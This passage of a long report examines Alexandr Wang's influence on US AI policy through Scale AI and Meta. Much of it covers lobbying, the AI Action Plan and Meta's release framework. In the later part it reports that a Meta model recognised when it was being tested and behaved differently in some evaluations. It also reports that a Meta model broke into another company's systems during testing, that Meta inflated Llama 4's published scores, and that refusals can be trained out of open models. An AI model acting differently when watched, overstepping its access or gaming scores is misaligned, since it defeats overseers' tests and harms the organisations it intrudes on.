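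This gave Scale a conflict of interest. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all bought its training data, so Scale could lose a major customer by rating one of their models poorly. Scale's workers could also write training examples that resembled the test questions, which could raise a customer's score without making its model more capable. Four months later Meta, which competes with most of the companies whose models Scale might test, bought 49% of Scale.

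Some features of the arrangement limit the harm. The institute helped write the tests. It has no direct power to regulate, as the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute* notes, so a good score is not a licence to sell anything. There is no public evidence that Scale has favoured a customer. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

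In a post on national security, Scale has since called third-party evaluators "the backbone" of a sound system and urged the government to commission tests for the most dangerous uses of AI before a crisis. The advice is sensible, and it would also create more work for Scale.

### Friends and former colleagues

Wang's best-documented friendship in Congress was with Mike Gallagher, a Republican who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. "Alex and I are actually friends, not like fake D.C. friends," Gallagher said at a Scale event in June 2023, adding that they had known each other for three years. Wang had briefed the committee twice in the preceding months. Its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, told Semafor that he found Wang "very insightful", and another Democrat, Ritchie Torres, called him "fiercely patriotic." Gallagher left Congress in April 2024, so he had no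 vote on the proposals Wang made in 2025. He later joined Palantir.

Wang attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Early the next month he was due to meet lawmakers and administration officials, according to Axios' *Scale AI CEO to meet with lawmakers, administration officials* (2025). He then flew to Paris for an AI summit, where President Macron invited him to a dinner for about 150 guests, including Vice President JD Vance. The Information reported that Wang was one of the few who gave remarks, on AI's growing role in defence. None of these accounts shows that an official changed a decision because of him.

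Michael Kratsios is a more important connection. He was chief technology officer of the United States in the first Trump administration. In July 2020 he also became acting under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's research, which made him the Pentagon's third-ranking official, according to ExecutiveGov's *Michael Kratsios Nominated by White House for OSTP Director*. He joined Scale as managing director in March 2021 and left in January 2025 to run the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on technology.

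The Army awarded Scale its $110 million contract in September 2020, while Kratsios was overseeing Pentagon research and six months before he joined the company. An Army contracting office made the award, and there is no evidence that he was involved.

Michael Kratsios had a lot of money in Scale. His first disclosure, republished as ProPublica's *Michael Kratsios*, lists $751,000 in salary and bonus, and vested stock options and shares each worth $1 million to $5 million. He gave up his unvested options when he left. His next report, *Public Financial Disclosure Report* (Kratsios, 2026), lists a retirement plan and a health savings account from his time there but no Scale shares or options, so he had disposed of the equity by the end of 2025. The report does not give the date, which could have mattered a great deal to him because Meta's deal in June 2025 doubled Scale's valuation.

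Federal ethics rules generally keep officials out of contracts and disputes involving a company they worked for in the past year, unless their agency authorises it. For Kratsios, that period ended in January 2026. This restriction does not cover broad policy such as a national AI plan, so he was free to work on the subjects Wang had raised with Trump.

Besides Kratsios, OSTP had another Scale alumnus, Ethan Klein. Trump's team picked him as the office's associate director for technology, according to ProPublica's *Ethan A. Klein*. His ethics agreement, filed with the U.S. Office of Government Ethics, lists Scale among the organisations he had left.

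The company also hired lobbyists. Revolving Door Project gives these totals:

| Year | Scale's lobbying | Outside firms named |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $340,000 | None |
| 2022 | $1,170,000 | Ballard Partners ($120,000) |
| 2023 | $860,000 | Cornerstone Government Affairs, Halcrow Group |
| 2024 | $860,000 | Cornerstone Government Affairs ($240,000) |

Susie Wiles, who later became Trump's chief of staff, used to work at Ballard, though Scale hired the firm while Biden was president. Much of the lobbying concerned the annual defence policy bill. Scale's spending was modest for Washington but substantial for a company of its size. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, and Meta about $24 million. Meta spent 28 times as much as Scale, but its revenue was almost 200 times as large.

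### What became of the proposals

The main test of whether policy followed Wang's advice is the AI Action Plan, which Kratsios co-wrote and the White House published in July 2025. The table compares Wang's proposals with the plan and related measures.

| Wang's proposal | Result | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Split AI spending 60/30/10 between compute, data and algorithms | Not adopted | The plan sets no such split |
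| Task force on rules affecting the AI workforce | Partly adopted | The plan backs training and a research hub on AI and jobs |
| All agencies AI-ready by 2027 | Partly adopted | The plan speeds up agencies' use of AI but sets no such deadline |
| World's cheapest energy | Partly adopted | The plan eases permits for data centres and backs new power supply |
| Regulation by sector, with federal testing standards | Partly adopted | The plan supports testing guidelines, and the 2026 defence act orders the Pentagon to write standards for assessing AI models |
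| National AI Data Reserve | Partly adopted | The Genesis Mission uses federal scientific data to train AI |
| Flagship AI agent programme at every agency | Not adopted | The plan does not require one, though the Pentagon has its own agent projects |
| Single federal AI standard | Partly adopted | The White House has acted against state laws and asked Congress to override them |
| Promotion of US technology abroad | Adopted | The plan and an executive order promote exports of complete AI systems |

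Whether policy followed Wang's advice is hardest to judge for the data reserve and the federal standard. The Genesis Mission, which Kratsios helped to introduce in November 2025, directs the Department of Energy and the national laboratories to use their datasets for scientific AI models, whereas Wang's proposed reserve was to cover the whole government. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and Congress also left preemption out of that year's defence bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. OSTP's later National Policy Framework made recommendations to Congress, but these cannot override state laws on their own.

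Other AI companies also supported most of what the government adopted. In March 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each sent the White House proposals for the plan. All three asked for more energy for AI and faster government adoption of it, and OpenAI and Google also wanted the federal government to override state AI laws. Without Wang, the administration would still have heard these ideas from much larger companies.

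Trump's officials also held many of these views already. Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025, the day before Wang's letter appeared. Kratsios led the American AI Initiative in Trump's first term and, according to the Revolving Door Project, argued then against regulation that would "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth". The 2019 order behind that initiative, issued two years before Scale hired Kratsios, told agencies to open more of their data to AI researchers.

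The most useful test of Wang's influence is the 60/30/10 split, his most distinctive request, which the government did not adopt. The strongest case for his influence is on data, because Kratsios spent nearly four years at Scale, which sold data, before he helped to launch the Genesis Mission. Kratsios presented the administration's plans for that mission and the AI Action Plan to a House committee in January 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OSTP Official Lays Out Details on White House AI Initiatives* (2026). His years at Scale may have made him keener on the idea, but he could have come to it without working there.

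Scale's growing sales have a similar explanation. The Pentagon was buying AI from almost every leading American developer. In July 2025, two months before Scale's CDAO agreement, it gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Despite its connections, Scale did not win the contract that best matched its original business. In September 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency awarded its largest data-labelling contract yet, with a ceiling of $708 million, to a smaller startup, Enabled Intelligence, as Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Loses to Smaller Startup in Bid for US Intel Work* (2025) reported.

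## What does Wang control at Meta, and what say does it give him on AI policy?

Wang runs the lab that builds Meta's AI models and, under the company's safety rules, approves their release. Meta also lobbies Washington far more than Scale ever did, but little in the public record connects Wang to that work.

### Why Zuckerberg hired him

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, the newest of its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Reviewers panned it. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Meta later admitted to using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its published test scores.

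Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, started asking outsiders for advice. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, retold the story from a podcast that he and Wang recorded. Wang was in a staff meeting when Zuckerberg messaged him to ask for a call, which lasted about 44 minutes. Two days later Wang sent a long memo advising Zuckerberg to rely on a small number of exceptional researchers and be willing to start again from scratch. Zuckerberg was unhappy with Llama's direction and wanted someone who could persuade the best people to leave rival labs. The Scale deal took five or six weeks from that first call, according to Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), a Chinese translation of another interview with Wang.

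Both men have reasons to make the decision look good in hindsight. But Wang was a sensible choice as a recruiter, since Scale had supplied most of the labs Meta wanted to hire from.

### What he runs

On 30 June 2025 Zuckerberg put Meta's AI businesses and projects under the new Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), as Fortune (2025) reported, and made Wang its head. In August Wang divided MSL into four groups, for frontier models, long-term research, products and infrastructure. Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub, led the product work, and Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, became chief scientist. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the older parts of the lab. Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's long-term research group, announced a month later that he was leaving.

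Hiring continued into 2026. Some offers to researchers reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares. Luke Metz joined from OpenAI in August and reports to Wang (Fried 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Wang keeps the structure very flat. Huxiu says more than 200 researchers answer directly to him, but it also puts the team at under 200.

Wang does not control all of Meta's AI work. In March 2026 the company created an applied AI engineering unit under Maher Saba, who reports to Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer. According to an internal memo that Kahn quoted, the unit's job was to build "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster." It was odd to give this job to someone else, because Wang made his name in data. Many observers thought Zuckerberg was hedging his bets. Wang works closely with Zuckerberg, who holds about 61% of Meta's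 shareholder votes and can overrule him on anything.

### The models

| Release in 2026 | Weights | How it compared |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (April) | Closed | Top five on an independent index, just behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (July) | Closed | Behind the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models on a coding leaderboard |
| Muse Glimmer (August) | Open | Small models that run on a laptop |
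| Muse Spark 1.3 (September) | Closed | "Very competitive with frontier models", according to Wang |
| Muse Wonder (October) | Closed | 44 on the same index, against 65 for the leader in November |
| Muse Spark Open (October) | Open | Best American open-weight model at release, behind two Chinese ones |

Muse Spark was the first model from Wang's lab. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, it scored 89.5%, behind three rivals that scored between 92.7% and 94.3%. It beat all three on a hard test of health questions. Meta said the model matched Llama 4 Maverick's abilities with less than a tenth of the computing power. Given what happened with Llama 4, the independent result matters more than Meta's claim. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reported that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gave Muse Spark 52 points on its Intelligence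 Index. The July update still trailed the best models at coding, according to Fortune (2026).

The lab's clearest success is a personal agent app, also called Muse. Wang said his team built a prototype within two weeks in February 2026, then spent seven months making it reliable. They listed more than 100 things it should be able to do, then tested and trained the model on each. The app launched in the United States on 8 September, became the most popular free app on Apple's store and passed 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks.

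Muse Wonder followed on 12 October, together with a stronger version called Muse Wonder Full. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, wrote that on traditional benchmarks the two were behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and similar to the best from OpenAI and Google. Artificial Analysis rated Muse Wonder less favorably, giving it 44 in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...* (November 2026) and Anthropic's leading model 65 in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The firm must have made its index harder since April, when the weaker Muse Spark scored 52. Fable 5.2 came out a month after Muse Wonder, and the 44 is not for the Full version, but the 21-point gap is still large.

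Witman reported that Meta expected capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026. That is nearly double the $72.2 billion it spent in 2025 and roughly ten times what it paid for its stake in Scale. Wang recalled that Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, repeatedly took him aside at a meeting in Hawaii in late 2025 and warned him that if the model failed, it would be "very, very bad in financial terms."

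Wang had never trained a frontier model when he took the job, and colleagues held it against him. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026), which drew on interviews with current and former employees, also described early research problems and difficult internal politics. Meta's releases since then have answered many of these concerns. The company went from an embarrassing model to one in the top five within ten months of hiring him, and had a hit app five months after that. But Meta had so much money and so many experienced researchers that these results are better evidence of Wang's ability to recruit and manage than of his scientific judgement.

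### Who approves a release

Meta updated its safety rules when it launched Muse Spark. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, staff first test a model without its safeguards for three kinds of catastrophic risk: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control. Wang, as chief AI officer, and the director of alignment and risk then assign a risk level. A model is "high" risk if releasing it could substantially help cause a catastrophe, for example by helping a small group make a biological weapon. Meta may release such a model only with Wang's approval and with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) applies the same standards to open and closed models.

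Wang has a conflict of interest because he is responsible for catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic and also decides whether his own lab's models are safe enough to release. The director of alignment and risk works under him. Employees can report breaches of the rules confidentially, but those reports go to Wang and the director as well as to Meta's internal governance staff, who also review risk management from time to time. The board oversees compliance, and the framework gives no outside body a veto.

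Muse Spark was an early test of the arrangement. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. A test is worthless if a model behaves well only when it detects the test, and Meta's framework lists this ability among those that could lead to a loss of control. Meta's follow-up found that the awareness had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. Meta concluded that this was "not a blocking concern" and released the model. Those results make the decision defensible, but the people who made it were also the ones who most wanted to launch the model.

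The next version did much better on a test of whether an AI agent will act against the people it works for. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives the new model a score of 1.1, down from 47.7 and close to the zero that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models achieved. Without safeguards, the model was still high risk for chemical and biological weapons, and Meta could not rule out high risk for cyberattacks.

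Wang told Axios in September 2026 that safety was "one of the most important topics internally right now." In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), he said Meta had spent more on safety and alignment but had "not yet had to pause" any work, unlike other leading labs. By then, one of Meta's models had broken into another company's systems during testing, after a contractor gave it internet access. Wang's tone has changed since early 2025, when he said leadership came before safety.

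Wang has said little in public about regulation or military AI since he joined Meta. His interviews are mostly about products. In June 2026, for instance, he said health would set Meta's next models apart, according to The News International's *Meta's chief AI officer says health will define its future models* (2026).

### Open models and China

Muse Spark was Meta's first major model with closed weights, but the company soon returned to open releases. In August 2026 it published Muse Glimmer along with a 6,500-word essay by Zuckerberg. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Zuckerberg wanted American open models to be the best in the world and thought that restricting foreign ones would not work. Zuckerberg also asked Washington to remove the obstacles that American developers face, including in getting training data.

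Meta followed with Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Wang called it "the most capable US open-weight model to date", according to The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). Lambert agreed, but placed it behind Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, two Chinese models that were already two to three months old. Sebastian Raschka calculated that Amazon's Ergo had become the best American open-weight model by early December. Wang has also said that Meta will keep its strongest model closed but continue to release good open ones, according to ITHome's *Meta首席AI官汪滔* (2026).

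Three months before that release, Meta had signed an open letter to Washington supporting open-weight models. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rallied companies behind it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, counted about 25 signatories and noted that OpenAI was missing. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* later listed OpenAI among them, so it may have signed late. The letter's main arguments are that open models give startups and universities access to AI, stop a few companies from controlling it, and improve security because more people can find and fix flaws. It also defends distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Kratsios, Wang's former colleague at Scale, had accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy an American model.

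This looks at first like a reversal for Wang, since anyone can use an open model, including the Chinese army. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to that army had built a military chatbot on an early Llama model. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Wang co-wrote, also called for keeping the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists.

But open release also fits his older call to promote American technology abroad, because a free American model competes directly with Chinese ones. Lambert found that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and ability. Open release is also consistent with Wang's view that military data matters more than access to models.

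Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more worried about what other people will do with the models. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them or see who is using them. In July he called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation, though he did not support a blanket ban on open weights.

Muse Spark Open probably does little to help China, since the Chinese army already has better open models from Chinese companies. The danger from criminals and terrorists is harder to dismiss. To prevent misuse of Muse Spark 1.1, Meta relied partly on watching for suspicious patterns in how customers used it, which Meta cannot do when people run a model on their own computers. Lambert thinks the open model is probably a version of the newer Muse Spark 1.2. Meta gave the open model extra safety training and advised users to add their own safeguards,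 but a determined user can skip those safeguards and retrain the model to remove its refusals.

Wang may also have an interest in open models as chair of Scale's board. In November 2024 Scale launched Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 for American national security work, and it could do the same with Muse. Under the licence that Lambert describes, companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta to build products on Muse Spark Open. Scale takes in about $80 million a month, so it would need such an agreement with the lab Wang runs.

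### Meta's lobbying and Wang's part in it

Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent $7.1 million, more than any other big technology company, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Issue One, which campaigns against money in politics, puts Meta's second-quarter spending at nearly $6 million and counts 86 lobbyists in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). At that rate Meta spends as much in two weeks as Scale did in all of 2024. Much of the lobbying is about other matters, such as privacy and children's safety online, but the first-quarter filing also covers AI, chips and training workers for AI.

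In 2025 Meta also set up political action committees, one of them for California, to support state candidates who favour light regulation of AI. It committed tens of millions of dollars to the committees.

There is no public evidence that Wang directed any of this. Joel Kaplan, a former aide to President George W. Bush, took over Meta's separate policy department in January 2025. Zuckerberg holds Meta's seat on the White House's AI advisory council and wrote the essay on open models. In his smaller documented role, Wang helped write Zuckerberg's 2025 memo on "personal superintelligence", the idea of giving everyone a powerful AI of their own, and announced in August 2026 that Meta was preparing to open Muse Spark 1.2.

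His power to approve releases may matter more to policy than either of those. The debate in Washington over whether to restrict open-weight models is partly about models Meta has already released.
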